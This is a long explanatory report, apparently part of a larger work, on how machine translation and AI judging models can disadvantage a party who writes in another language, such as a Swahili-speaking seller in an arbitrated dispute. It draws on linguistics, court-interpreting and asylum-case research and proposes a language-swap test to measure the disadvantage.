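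All of these comparisons were within a single language, such as human Yoruba against machine Yoruba. In the tile dispute, the judging model would compare the buyer's original English with English translated from the seller's Swahili. Applying the results there is an inference, and translation could help or hurt the seller. A fluent translator might turn the seller's informal Swahili into smooth, predictable English that the model prefers to the buyer's hurried emails. A weaker translator might produce odd phrases that make an honest account sound evasive.

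The results for English, one of the 30 languages, are the closest available evidence for this case. The unmodified judge chose between original English and English that had been machine-translated into another language and back, and scored between 0.045 and 0.072 on the three test sets. It therefore rejected the machine text over 90% of the time when its choices were consistent. But the machine text contained a planted error here too, so these scores don't show which text the judge would choose if neither contained an error.

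They do suggest a different problem for the seller. A judge good at spotting faults in English will also spot faults that the translator introduced, and may count them against the seller. If a mistranslation makes the seller contradict the delivery note, a careful judge will treat that as evidence against the seller. A bad translation would then harm the seller more under a better judge.

Retraining the judge can reduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to separate signs of translation from the information it needs for a verdict. On reading-comprehension material with planted errors, its average bias score fell from 0.081 to 0.012 in high-resource languages, but only from 0.126 to 0.097 in low-resource ones, where the bias had been worse. The retrained judge was also more accurate overall. An operator would need an open model and suitable training data to do the same.

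### Putting both texts through the same process

An operator could try to make the two texts more alike by machine-translating the buyer's English into Swahili and back. Both sides' statements would then be machine-translated English, so the judging model would be less likely to favor one for its style. This would also address the seller's reasonable complaint that only one party's words were machine-translated.

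The treatment isn't equal, though, because the seller's text is translated once, while the buyer's, which was readable to begin with, is translated twice. Suppose each translation has a 98% chance of preserving any given fact, errors are independent, and a case depends on ten facts in each statement. The chance that all ten facts survive is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, for the seller and 0.98²⁰, or 67%, for the buyer.

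The real error rates are unknown, but round-trip translation can visibly damage a text, as happened to the maths problems in the experiment by Yung and colleagues. The buyer could also object that the service had altered evidence only to make it worse. Nobody knows whether the judging model favours translated English or penalises it, so the operator might be correcting a bias that doesn't exist.

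If the service translated both statements into a third language, such as French, each would be translated once and the judging model would read neither party's original wording. Zhou and colleagues found that judges did comparatively well in European languages. But translators handle English to French much better than Swahili to French, so the seller's statement would still contain more errors. Using French would also introduce errors into the buyer's statement and make the file harder for an English-speaking arbitrator to check.

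A less destructive option would be to leave both statements intact and have one model restate each in English as a numbered list of claims with references to the evidence. Both parties' claims would then be in the same plain style, and the judging model could compare the lists before reading the full texts. A restatement can still drop a qualification such as "as far as I know", and it can't recover anything the translator lost, so each party would need to check its list in its own language. The operator could run a language-swap test with and without the lists to see whether they reduce the effect of language on the outcome.

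## What a statement loses in translation

A translator can get every fact in a statement right and still change the party's case. The translation may present an accident as something the seller did, a guess as a fact, or a furious complaint as a mild one. Checks for omissions and refusals won't catch these changes, because every sentence still has an English counterpart. Some of the changes alter what the party has claimed, while others alter only the impression the party makes, which can also affect the outcome.

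### Who caused the event

Spanish speakers say *se me cayó* when something slips out of their hands. *Cayó* means "fell", *me* means "to me", and *se* here marks the fall as something that happened on its own. A close translation is "it fell, and it happened to me". The usual English translation, "I dropped it", presents the speaker as the person who performed the action.

Filipović (2022), in *From the Crime Scene to the Language Lab and Back*, describes a police case in California. A suspect who spoke only Spanish, describing how they had carried the victim downstairs, said *se me cayó en las escaleras*, which means "I dropped her on the stairs by accident". The suspect's relative, interpreting at the scene, translated it as "I dropped her on the stairs". This wasn't strictly wrong, because English speakers use that sentence for both accidents and deliberate acts. But the officer apparently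 understood it as a confession to murder, in a state with the death penalty, and nobody who questioned the suspect later seemed to notice the denial of intent. Filipović could not find out how the case ended because the transcripts were anonymous.

Every English version has a drawback. "I dropped her" leaves intent unclear. "She fell" omits the speaker, whom the Spanish includes, and could sound evasive. "I dropped her by accident" has the right meaning, but interpreters learn not to add words the speaker didn't use. Filipović suggests that they could add the phrase if they explain why, and that the officer should ask when the wording leaves intent unclear. When a machine translates a filed statement, there is normally nobody to ask.

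The problem also arises in translation from English into Spanish. "The carrier broke a crate" doesn't show whether the carrier meant to. A Spanish translator would usually choose between *rompió una caja*, which suggests intent, and *se le rompió una caja*, which presents the break as an accident. Either choice could add an accusation or an excuse that the English-speaking party never made.

This kind of wording affects how people assign blame. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky ran three experiments in English. In the first, students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. The agentive version had "she toppled the candle" where the non-agentive version had "the candle toppled", with similar changes through the rest of the story. Both versions had the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The students rated Mrs Smith's blame and decided how much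 of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

Participants in the second experiment read the same story but also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. This tested whether wording affects the payment even when readers already have a blame rating. The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some participants only read about it, while others also watched the video, before or after reading.

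| Experiment | Participants | Average blame, agentive and non-agentive | Average payment, agentive and non-agentive | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 | 4.83 and 4.01 out of 7 | $935 and $689 | 36% |
| Restaurant fire with a panel's rating | 179 | Not asked | $731 and $578 | 26% |
| Super Bowl | 589 | 38.8% and 30.5% | $88,818 and $57,989 | 53% |

In the second experiment, raising the panel's rating of Mrs Smith from 1 (nearly blameless) to 7 (almost entirely to blame) increased the average payment from $426 to $974. Changing the wording changed the payment by $153, over a quarter as much. In the third, watching the video made no reliable difference to the effect of the wording. The 53% is less dependable than the other figures, because participants read in the question that a court had dismissed the actual fine, and most chose to fine Timberlake nothing.

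The effect seems robust in English but weaker in other languages. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*. They confirmed the results with American readers, but with Croatian students reading in Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment. Posavec extended that work to more scenarios in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on punishment in any.

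*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) also reports a mixed result. In the experiment, 122 students read about an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice. The average responsibility they assigned to the AI was 49.9 out of 100 with agentive wording and 49.1 without it. Agentive wording increased the AI's share only among students with little experience of AI. A specialist arbitrator might likewise be less susceptible than a student, though the experiment concerned a machine's responsibility, not a person's.

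These experiments don't match the Spanish case exactly, because "the candle toppled" leaves out Mrs Smith, while *se me cayó* still mentions the speaker. A translation such as "it slipped out of my hands" falls between the two versions that Fausey and Boroditsky compared, so its effect is unknown. Adding "by accident" may not be enough, since both stories already described an accident and readers of the agentive one still thought Mrs Smith should pay more.

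English readers may also draw conclusions from a choice that the speaker never made. An English writer who chooses "I dropped it" over "it fell" may seem to be accepting responsibility. A Spanish speaker whose *se me cayó* was translated as "I dropped it" did not make that choice. All these experiments used human readers, so an operator would have to test similar pairs of stories on the judging model to learn whether it reacts the same way.

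### Certainty and the source of knowledge

A seller might write *huenda mnunuzi alisaini*, Swahili for "perhaps the buyer signed". If the English translation omits "perhaps", the seller's guess becomes an assertion, and the seller will look dishonest instead of unsure if the buyer can disprove it.

Even a translator that keeps the doubt has to choose how to express it. Filipović describes an experiment in which people read mock witness statements and rated the witness's certainty and reliability. Native English speakers treated "the man may have dropped the bag" and "the man might have dropped the bag" as equally reliable. People who had learned English as a second language trusted "may" more, probably because textbooks teach that "might" is weaker. Many international arbitrators are second-language readers of English, and a translator could use either verb for *huenda*.

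Some languages also mark how the speaker knows something. In Turkish, *kasalar kırıldı* means "the crates broke" and normally presents the event as something the speaker witnessed or knows for certain. *Kasalar kırılmış* also means that the crates broke, but it indicates that the speaker heard or inferred this. Translating both as "the crates broke" is grammatical, but it makes hearsay look like eyewitness evidence. "The crates apparently broke" keeps the distinction, but "apparently" can suggest that the speaker doubts the story, which the Turkish ending doesn't necessarily do. Filipović expects this contrast, like the one over intent, to matter more for witness evidence than differences such as word order.

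### Apology, anger and distress

Swahili speakers say *pole* to someone who has suffered a misfortune, whoever caused it. A seller might write *pole kwa hasara*, roughly "my sympathy for your loss", to a buyer whose tiles broke. To ask forgiveness, the seller would more likely use *samahani* or *nisamehe*. English "sorry" can translate all three, so the seller's sympathy can end up in the file as an apology for breaking the tiles. "I apologise for the loss" would be a worse translation of *pole kwa hasara*, because it rules out the sympathetic meaning.

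An interpreter can keep the practical point of an angry remark and lose its force. In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale discusses a daughter interpreting for her Italian father in a negotiation. The father said *Digli che è un imbecille*, "tell him he's an idiot", and the daughter said "My father won't accept your offer." The other side learned that he had rejected the offer but not how insulting he found it, which could matter to a mediator planning the next offer.

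Trained interpreters also struggle with insults. In an experiment that Filipović reports, students of English–Spanish interpreting often made an insult milder or harsher, or left it untranslated. They tended to choose words with similar dictionary meanings instead of words that would offend equally. In a second experiment, native speakers of British English and European Spanish rated the offensiveness of insults in their own languages, and the Spanish speakers generally gave higher ratings, even for close equivalents. A literal translation may therefore make a Spanish speaker's complaint of abuse look less serious than it was.

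A writer's distress is hard to separate from the facts. A customer who writes in broken, repetitive sentences after an injury may be showing its effects. A translator that tidies those sentences makes the account easier to follow but removes some of the signs of the writer's condition.

### Terms, ambiguity and dialect

Sometimes English has no word with the same range of meanings, or the party has used a vague word on purpose. The table gives examples that could come up in the tile dispute.

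| Feature | Original | Meaning | What may change in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | *dhamana* | A guarantee, a warranty, security for a debt, or bail | The obligation that the seller accepted |
| Kinship term | *ndugu yangu* | My brother, sister, cousin or other relative | How close the seller is to a witness |
| Deliberate ambiguity | *tutafidia hasara* | We will compensate for loss (Swahili has no word for "the") | Whether the promise covers the whole loss |
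| Dialect | *vilivunjika ndiani*, in Mombasa Swahili | They broke on the way (standard Swahili has *njiani*) | Where the damage happened, if the translator doesn't know the local form |

Filipović found similar difficulties in over 200 transcripts of British and American police communication. In interviews with interpreters, the difficulties included ambiguities that were hard to reproduce, names of crimes that didn't match across legal systems, and words that minority communities used in their own way.

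A translation should preserve deliberate ambiguity. If *dhamana* is unclear, the service can ask the seller which kind of guarantee the contract provided. But negotiators sometimes choose a phrase because both sides can accept it while disagreeing about what it covers. Translating *tutafidia hasara* as "we will pay for the whole loss" settles a point the parties left open. "We will compensate for loss" is awkward English, but it keeps the point open.

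Some misunderstandings have causes other than translation. In *Police interviews with suspects*, Filipović analysed 27 British interviews, 17 with interpreters and 10 entirely in English. Long or complicated questions caused problems in 20 of them, including some of the English-only ones. A badly drafted question from the mediator could therefore confuse both parties before the translator adds any error.

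### How an interpreter's style changes a witness's credibility

The best evidence of how an interpreter's style affects a decision-maker comes from research on court interpreting. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, Berk-Seligson (2002) studied Spanish testimony interpreted into English. According to Hale's account of the method, mock jurors heard the same testimony in one of two interpretations, one that kept the witness's polite forms of address and one that omitted them. Overall, they rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept the polite forms.

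Interpreters also add politeness. The Open University's *Remaining impartial* gives the example of a witness who answered "No" and an interpreter who said "No, sir". Translating polite words literally can distort a statement too. Hale points out that Spanish speakers use *señor* more often than English speakers use "sir", and that it conveys less deference. Translating every *señor* as "sir" can therefore make an ordinary Spanish speaker sound servile.

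Hedges, such as "sort of" and "I think", can also affect a verdict. Earlier research had found that mock jurors thought less of witnesses who used powerless speech, which includes hesitations, hedges and fillers. Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, tested this with Hispanic jurors and a prosecution witness. When the witness testified in Spanish through an interpreter, 47% of jurors convicted if the testimony had no hedges or hesitations, and 34% if it had them. The size of the effect depended partly on the juror's dominant language.

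Hale compared original testimony with its interpretation in 17 Australian court cases, covering 1,379 answers. The interpreters hesitated more and made more grammatical errors than the witnesses, but left out many of the witnesses' repetitions, fillers and hedges. Hale then had mock jurors rate testimony from four witnesses in several versions. A polished English version, with hesitations, hedges and all other features of "powerless" speech removed, got the best ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence. An English version that copied the witness's manner as closely as possible got almost the same ratings as Spanish speakers gave the original.

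Machine translation of a written statement probably resembles the polished version more than the interpreters' own performances, because it adds no hesitations and usually corrects grammar. Hale's results suggest this could make a party seem more credible than the original would. But translated prose may also have a narrower vocabulary, and Kendro (2026) found that several measures of vocabulary variety predicted how credible people thought a witness statement was. Native speakers' statements got better ratings than second-language speakers' even after Kendro controlled for those measures. A translation that resembles a second-language writer's English might get lower ratings too.

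### How current translators handle tone

Recent tests of machine translation suggest that tone often survives between well-resourced languages. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), researchers translated collections of English social media posts about moral and political subjects into Polish. A language model checked about 200 posts from each collection, found no problem in 94.6% of them, and gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10. The lowest-scoring collections, at 8.5, included three with a lot of dialect, such as African American English, which the translator had to paraphrase.

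The grading scheme treated softened tone as a minor issue, like formatting faults. That is reasonable for research on large collections of posts, but in a dispute over harassment the softened phrase may be the main evidence. In several of the collections, a further 2% of posts had serious errors, including reversed meanings. At that rate, a submission of 50 post-length passages would contain one such error on average. The test covered translation from English, so it gives little reassurance about translation from Swahili into English.

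*Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) measured politeness, intimacy and formality more directly. The researchers trained models to score each quality in several languages, then compared the scores of texts before and after translation. Google Translate preserved style better on average than the other systems, but the results were worst in non-Western languages. Some of that gap may be because the scoring models were less accurate in those languages.

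Formality is difficult even for a good translator when one language builds it into grammar. Japanese verbs, unlike English ones, change form to show respect and social distance. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating into Japanese often use a level of formality that is too casual or otherwise wrong. An English-speaking mediator's neutral question could therefore sound rude to a Japanese party, whose irritated answer would then puzzle the mediator.

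Much less is known about hedging. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) reports that models already rival professional translators on literal accuracy. Its researchers knew of no published work, however, on whether better prompts help models reproduce the formality, directness or softening phrases that readers in the other culture expect. Even prompts that did this might not help in a dispute. If a translator replaces a seller's blunt Swahili refusal with the polite one an English reader expects, it has adapted well to the culture but changed the evidence of how the seller replied.

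### Why translation scores miss these losses

The standard word-matching scores can miss a changed meaning as easily as an omitted sentence. The best known, BLEU, counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference version:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word runs in the translation that also appear in the reference, and *B* reduces the score if the translation is shorter than the reference.

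Suppose the reference is "The carrier dropped the crates on the quay before the buyer signed," and a translator writes "The seller dropped the crates on the quay before the buyer signed." Only one word is wrong. The shares of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference are 11/12, 9/11, 8/10 and 7/9. The translation therefore scores 0.83 out of 1, even though the error makes the seller admit to the damage.

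Another translator writes, "It was the carrier who dropped the boxes onto the dock, and only then did the buyer sign." This version has the right meaning, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole set of texts, which avoids such extreme scores, but the wrong version would still score higher.

Translating from Japanese risks attributing an act to the wrong person, because speakers often leave out the subject. *Watte shimaimashita* means "broke it, regrettably", and only the context shows who broke it. According to *JP-TL-Bench*, translation systems often guess wrongly and swap people's roles, and sentence-level scores such as BLEU don't reflect the error.

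Newer automatic metrics compare meanings instead of matching words, so they should handle the paraphrase better, but a lost "perhaps" may still barely change the overall score. The reference translation may have the same fault. If a human translator wrote "I dropped it" for *se me cayó*, a machine that wrote "it slipped out of my hands" would lose marks for the better translation.

*Be My Cheese?* (2026) argues that current tests concentrate on vocabulary and grammar and miss cultural nuance. The study instead had five native speakers of each of 15 languages rate translations from seven models. Native speakers of the target language can tell when a sentence is rude or unnatural, but they also need to read the original language to tell whether a witness was equally rude in it.

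### When losing tone is an advantage

Some of this loss may be welcome. A mediator in the tile dispute may not want the buyer to read every insult in the seller's first draft. An adjudicator should decide who broke the tiles without favouring the more elegant writer. If translation puts an educated exporter and a warehouse worker into similar plain English, it removes an unfair advantage.

Angermeyer (2005), in *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, makes a related argument against Hale, who wants interpreters to reproduce a witness's style, including hesitations and grammatical mistakes, so that jurors can judge the witness as they would have in the original language. Angermeyer replies that jurors who distrust powerless speech are relying on stereotypes, since a hesitant witness isn't necessarily less truthful, and that an interpreter who imitates the style helps those stereotypes affect how jurors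 judge the witness. He adds that some of the "errors" Hale would reproduce are normal features of non-standard Spanish, and that imitating them in English would require interpreters to guess which English speakers the witness resembles.

In Hale's most striking result, the faithful version got almost the same ratings as the original, which shows that interpreters can preserve a witness's manner. It also means that the English speakers probably shared whatever prejudice the Spanish speakers had about that manner. The result is a success if the aim is to give the witness the same hearing as in Spanish, but not necessarily if the aim is to give a fairer one.

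Angermeyer's argument is convincing for accent, dialect, grammar and fillers such as "well". It is less convincing for hedges, which the research on powerless speech puts in the same category. "Well, the buyer signed" and "I think the buyer signed" both sound less confident than "the buyer signed", but only the second makes a weaker claim. Removing "I think" therefore changes the testimony, not just the witness's style.

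The same distinction applies to tone. A translation can omit anger that shows only that the seller dislikes the buyer. It has to keep a threat at its original strength, because the threat may be the conduct in dispute or may explain why the other party signed. An apology may be evidence of responsibility, so an expression of sympathy shouldn't be translated as an apology. Suppose the seller told the carrier, "For the last time, strap the crates down." The impatience is evidence that the seller had already given the warning at least once. Translating the sentence as "Please secure the crates" would lose that evidence.

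A translator working on one sentence can't reliably tell which kind of tone it contains, because that depends on what the parties disagree about. It therefore makes more sense to translate at full strength first and soften the tone in a separate step. The mediator could give the buyer a calmer summary while the judging model reads the complete version. If the translator did the softening, it would soften some languages more than others, so one party's threats could be translated at full strength while its opponent's were reduced to complaints.

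## Whether translation disadvantages those who write in their own language

The seller in Mombasa risks being mistranslated, while the buyer in Leeds doesn't. Whether this leaves the seller worse off depends on the alternatives, because the seller has to communicate with an English-language mediator somehow. The judging model could read the Swahili directly, or the seller could write in English as a second language or pay a human translator.

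| Way of filing | Where errors come from | Money | Time | Control over wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The translator's mistakes, which the seller may be unable to spot | Very little | Minutes | Ends when the seller files |
| Direct reading | The judging model's misreadings, which leave no text to check | None | None | The seller's own words reach the model |
| Writing in English | The seller's own mistakes, and points that are too hard to express | None | Hours or days of extra work | Full, within the limits of the seller's English |
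| Human translator | The human translator's mistakes | A fee, often per word | Days, plus the time to find someone | Shared, since the two can discuss a phrase |

If the seller's statement and messages come to 3,000 words and a human translator charges 10 cents a word, the seller pays a $300 fee that the buyer doesn't. That fee is small beside a $25,000 claim, but it is 15% of a $2,000 one. The seller might also lose two or three of the ten business days that the American Arbitration Association's rules allow for a response, a delay the buyer doesn't face.

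Human translators can also be hard to find. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. They work with speech rather than documents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many people could translate a written statement.

### Having the model read the original

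Direct reading costs the seller nothing, but a judging model with weak Swahili may misjudge the statement, and it is hard to predict in which direction. Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the organisation behind Firefox, found errors in both directions in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. A guardrail is a model that checks another model's answers against a written policy. Three chatbots answered the same 30 questions about asylum in both English and Farsi. Two guardrails, FlowJudge and Glider, scored the answers, as did one of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi.

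The table shows how much higher the English answers scored than the Farsi ones when the policy was in English. The human scores appear twice because the guardrails use different scales.

| Chatbot | Human, 1–5 scale | FlowJudge, 1–5 scale | Human, 0–4 scale | Glider, 0–4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Small | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

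The human reader thought the English answers were somewhat better. FlowJudge understated or reversed that difference, which favoured the Farsi answers. Glider exaggerated it for two of the three chatbots. A party whose submission was read untranslated could therefore gain or lose, depending on which model the operator had chosen. The experiment was small, with one human reader, and the two columns of human scores differ enough for Mistral Small that the smaller gaps mean little.

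Other models may share FlowJudge's leniency. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judging models rated more leniently in languages with less training text. Leniency might help the seller if the mediator scored each side's case separately. But a model that is lenient because it misses faults in Swahili could also miss the seller's best argument.

The language of the rules also affected scores. When the Mozilla.ai researchers changed only the policy from English to Farsi, Glider's score for the same answer moved by two points or more in 22 to 32 of 60 cases, depending on the chatbot. FlowJudge's score moved that much in two cases at most. Glider also made up names that weren't in the answers, and in one case treated the user as Syrian although the question gave no nationality. If a judging model made up a detail like that while reading a submission in Swahili,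 an arbitrator would have no English version to check it against.

### Writing in English

A seller with reasonable English could do without the translator and keep full control of the text, but would probably seem less credible. Raver, Lindholm and colleagues (2023), in *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*, showed 121 people in Sweden a film of a staged stabbing, then interviewed half of them in Swedish and half in English. The two groups remembered the event about equally well, giving on average 36.9 correct details and 7.6 wrong ones in Swedish, and 35.5 and 7.4 in English.

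Another 202 people each watched one of 36 recordings from these interviews and rated the witness's credibility from 1 to 7. The average was 4.85 for testimony in Swedish and 4.51 for testimony in English, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). English was a second language for the raters as well as the witnesses, so an arbitrator who is a native English speaker might react differently.

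Research on accents gives no clear answer either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes many studies in which people found speakers with foreign accents less credible, including as eyewitnesses. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* lists several failed attempts to reproduce an influential result of this kind. Kendro's finding that readers rated second-language writers' statements lower is more relevant to the seller, because a written submission has no accent.

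Machine translation might avoid some of that penalty, because it usually produces smooth English. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that clumsy wording reduces people's trust in a machine translation more than errors of meaning do. If arbitrators react the same way, a fluent translation with a wrong fact could be more convincing than the seller's own awkward but accurate English. The seller would have to choose between sounding credible and knowing exactly what the file contains. All of this evidence concerns human readers, and an AI judge may respond differently to second-language English.

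### How small error rates add up

A translator that gets 99% of facts right sounds safe, but a dispute usually involves many facts. If a statement contains *n* material facts and the translator gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 40 material facts, an error rate of 1% gives a 33% chance of at least one error, and a rate of 5% gives 87%. The average number of errors is 0.4 in the first case and 2 in the second. For the buyer's untranslated statement, the chance is zero. (The buyer isn't completely safe, since they read the seller's case in translation and may spend a reply on a claim that the seller never made.)

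The result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Errors often come in groups, such as when the translator misunderstands a trade term and repeats the mistake throughout. Suppose the 40 facts fall into eight groups of five, and the translator gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error drops from 87% to 34%. The average number of errors per statement is still two, but any statement with an error has at least five.

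The calculation also counts every error as if it could affect the decision. If only a quarter of errors could, the relevant error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%, and the chance of at least one such error is 40%. Some errors may even help the seller, for example by weakening an admission. The formula therefore gives the seller's exposure to error, which isn't the same as the seller's disadvantage.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports an audit in which at least 98.6% of the numbers in English maths problems survived machine translation, whatever the target language. Across all the test material, 1.2% of the translations that had passed the format checks were still in English. Numbers are among the easiest things to translate, and the originals were tidy English texts, so a rate of 1% is probably optimistic for Swahili phone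 messages.

### Evidence from asylum cases

One mistranslated word can be enough to lose a case. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who told US interviewers she had been alone during a particular event. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and the court denied her claim because the accounts didn't match. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The English sentence would have looked normal if read without the interview.

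Other reports describe similar failures. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* tells of a woman who described abuse by *mi jefe*, a colloquial Spanish term for "my father". The translation rendered this as "my boss", and she was at first refused asylum. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* describes a Brazilian man who couldn't read or write and dictated his application into a translation app while in detention. The app got the names of his city and state wrong and reversed some sentences. A translator who later helped him thinks these errors led to his early requests for release being rejected.

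These cases show how mistranslation can do harm, but not how often. Most of the accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, a group that provides human translation and campaigns against relying on machines. The details vary between accounts, and the figures are translators' estimates rather than measured error rates. OPB's *Lost in translation* appears to describe the same "I" and "we" case but gives the language as Dari. In Rest of World, one of the group's translators expects at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if they rely on machines. In Context, a translator estimates that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his own Afghan cases.

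AI translators have improved since 2023 but still make mistakes. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, the Canadian government's AI translator, made many errors in its first six months.

Human interpreting has caused the same kind of harm. The Federal Court of Australia found that translation failures at a visa hearing had directly caused the tribunal's findings against the applicant's credibility, on which it based its decision. In *Satnam Singh v. Jefferson Sessions* (2017), the US Ninth Circuit attributed inconsistencies in an asylum seeker's evidence to apparent translation errors, not dishonesty, and sent the case back. Paying for a human interpreter may therefore reduce the risk but does not remove it, and these applicants had to go to court to get the errors recognised.

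Machine translation can also arouse suspicion even if it is sound. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a UK asylum appeal in which a witness wrote a letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and had his daughter compare the versions. The letter still ended with the chatbot's offer to adjust the wording, which gave the judge the impression that AI had drafted it. The witness was there to explain, and nobody argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI translation. He might not have had the chance to explain in a case decided on documents alone.

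All these people were judged on texts they didn't fully control. Smith-Khan argues that asylum applicants have to communicate credibly even though institutions control much of how their words are recorded and assessed. AI can reduce their control further. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, since April 2026 all UK asylum caseworkers have had a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise interviews.

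Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary that the decision-maker reads. Of 203 summaries officials checked, 45 failed. The tool summarises rather than translates, but the seller could face a similar problem if they can correct only the Swahili and the decision depends on the English.

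### Measuring the disadvantage

The language-swap test measures the disadvantage through outcomes. The operator runs the same case twice, changing only one party's language. In one run, the seller files in English. In the other, the seller files the same statement in Swahili and the translator puts it into English. Let *b* be the number of cases that the seller wins in English but loses after translation, *c* the number that change the other way, and *n* the total number of cases. Then

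net disadvantage = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose that in 400 cases, 36 outcomes turn against the translated party, 16 turn in its favour and 348 stay the same. The net disadvantage is 20/400, or 5 percentage points. If translation made no difference, the 52 changes should split about evenly, with 26 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

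(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20² / 52 ≈ 7.7

This gives a p-value of about 0.006, so an imbalance this large would be rare if translation had no effect. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points. The calculation assumes the cases are independent, and 400 variations on 20 stories would be much weaker evidence than 400 unrelated cases.

The test can't show why the seller lost more often. The translator may have changed the facts, or the judging model may have reacted to the style of translated English. The operator could replace the machine translation with a careful human one and run the cases again. If the disadvantage disappeared, the machine translation would be the likely cause, though the operator would still have to compare the texts to tell factual errors from differences in style. Having the model read the original Swahili would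 show whether the seller does better without translation.

The test also doesn't show which of the 52 changes were due to translation, because some models give different answers when given the same case twice. Running the English version twice would show how often this happens. Random changes should go both ways about equally, so they are unlikely to explain the whole 5-point difference, but they may account for many of the 52.

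If the operator makes the Swahili statements by translating English ones, they will probably be tidier and easier to translate back than what a seller would write on a phone, so the test would understate the disadvantage.

The closest published experiment is in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026). Four judging models chose the better of two answers to 419 questions, in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Changing the language changed 10.7 to 14.4% of the verdicts, and all four models were most accurate in English. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published figures imply that about 85 of 838 verdicts changed from right in English to wrong in Chinese and 33 changed the other way, a net loss of about 6 percentage points in accuracy.

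Much of the instability had nothing to do with language. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of the English results on average. The 13% of outcomes that changed in the worked example would be unremarkable by that standard, so the evidence of disadvantage is the imbalance between 36 and 16.

Yin changed the language of both answers together, so the main results show that the models judged less accurately in Chinese, not that they favoured one side. In a separate test, the models compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie 82 to 98% of the time, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found a preference for English. But models are trained on far more Chinese text than Swahili, so Yin's result offers the seller little reassurance.

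No published study seems to have tested how translated parties fare before an AI mediator. *SoCRATES* (2026) had eight models mediate simulated disputes between parties with different cultural identities, but every conversation was in English, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test multilingual mediation. The models were less successful at bringing parties to agreement when their culture was further from US norms. A seller from Mombasa might therefore be at a disadvantage even when writing perfect English, and a language-swap test wouldn't detect that, because the seller's culture is the same in both runs.

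### Whether another pivot language would be fairer

English is the usual target language because translators and judging models tend to work best in it. Translating into a language neither party used, such as French, would expose both to translation errors, though not equally.

Suppose the translator gets 4% of facts wrong when translating from Swahili into English, 5% from Swahili into French and 1% from English into French. The table shows the chance of at least one error in a statement with 40 facts.

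| Pivot language | Seller, writing in Swahili | Buyer, writing in English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| French | 87% | 33% | 54 points |

Translating into French narrows the gap by 26 points but leaves both statements with more errors. If errors in the buyer's statement weaken the buyer's case, the seller may win more often, which is an argument for using French. But some of those wins would be mistakes, and a mediator shouldn't correct one unfairness by deciding more cases wrongly.

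A third language may also be less neutral than it looks. Context quotes a policy analyst who says that English and a few other well-resourced languages become intermediaries through which translation models view the world. A Swahili statement translated into French could therefore pick up English assumptions even if the operator did not choose English as the pivot. Making Swahili the pivot would shift the translation risk to the buyer and require the judging model to weigh both statements in a language it reads less well.

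English is easier to defend when it is neither party's language. If the buyer wrote in Turkish, each statement would need one translation, and English would probably be the most accurate choice as well as a neutral one. The seller would still be worse off if the translator handled Turkish better than Swahili.

In some disputes, the choice of language is political. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, whose native languages were Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. The organisers saw language as part of the power imbalance between the sides and thought it crucial that people could take part in their own language. Translating all submissions into Hebrew, or all into Arabic, could look like taking a side in such a setting, however good the translation.

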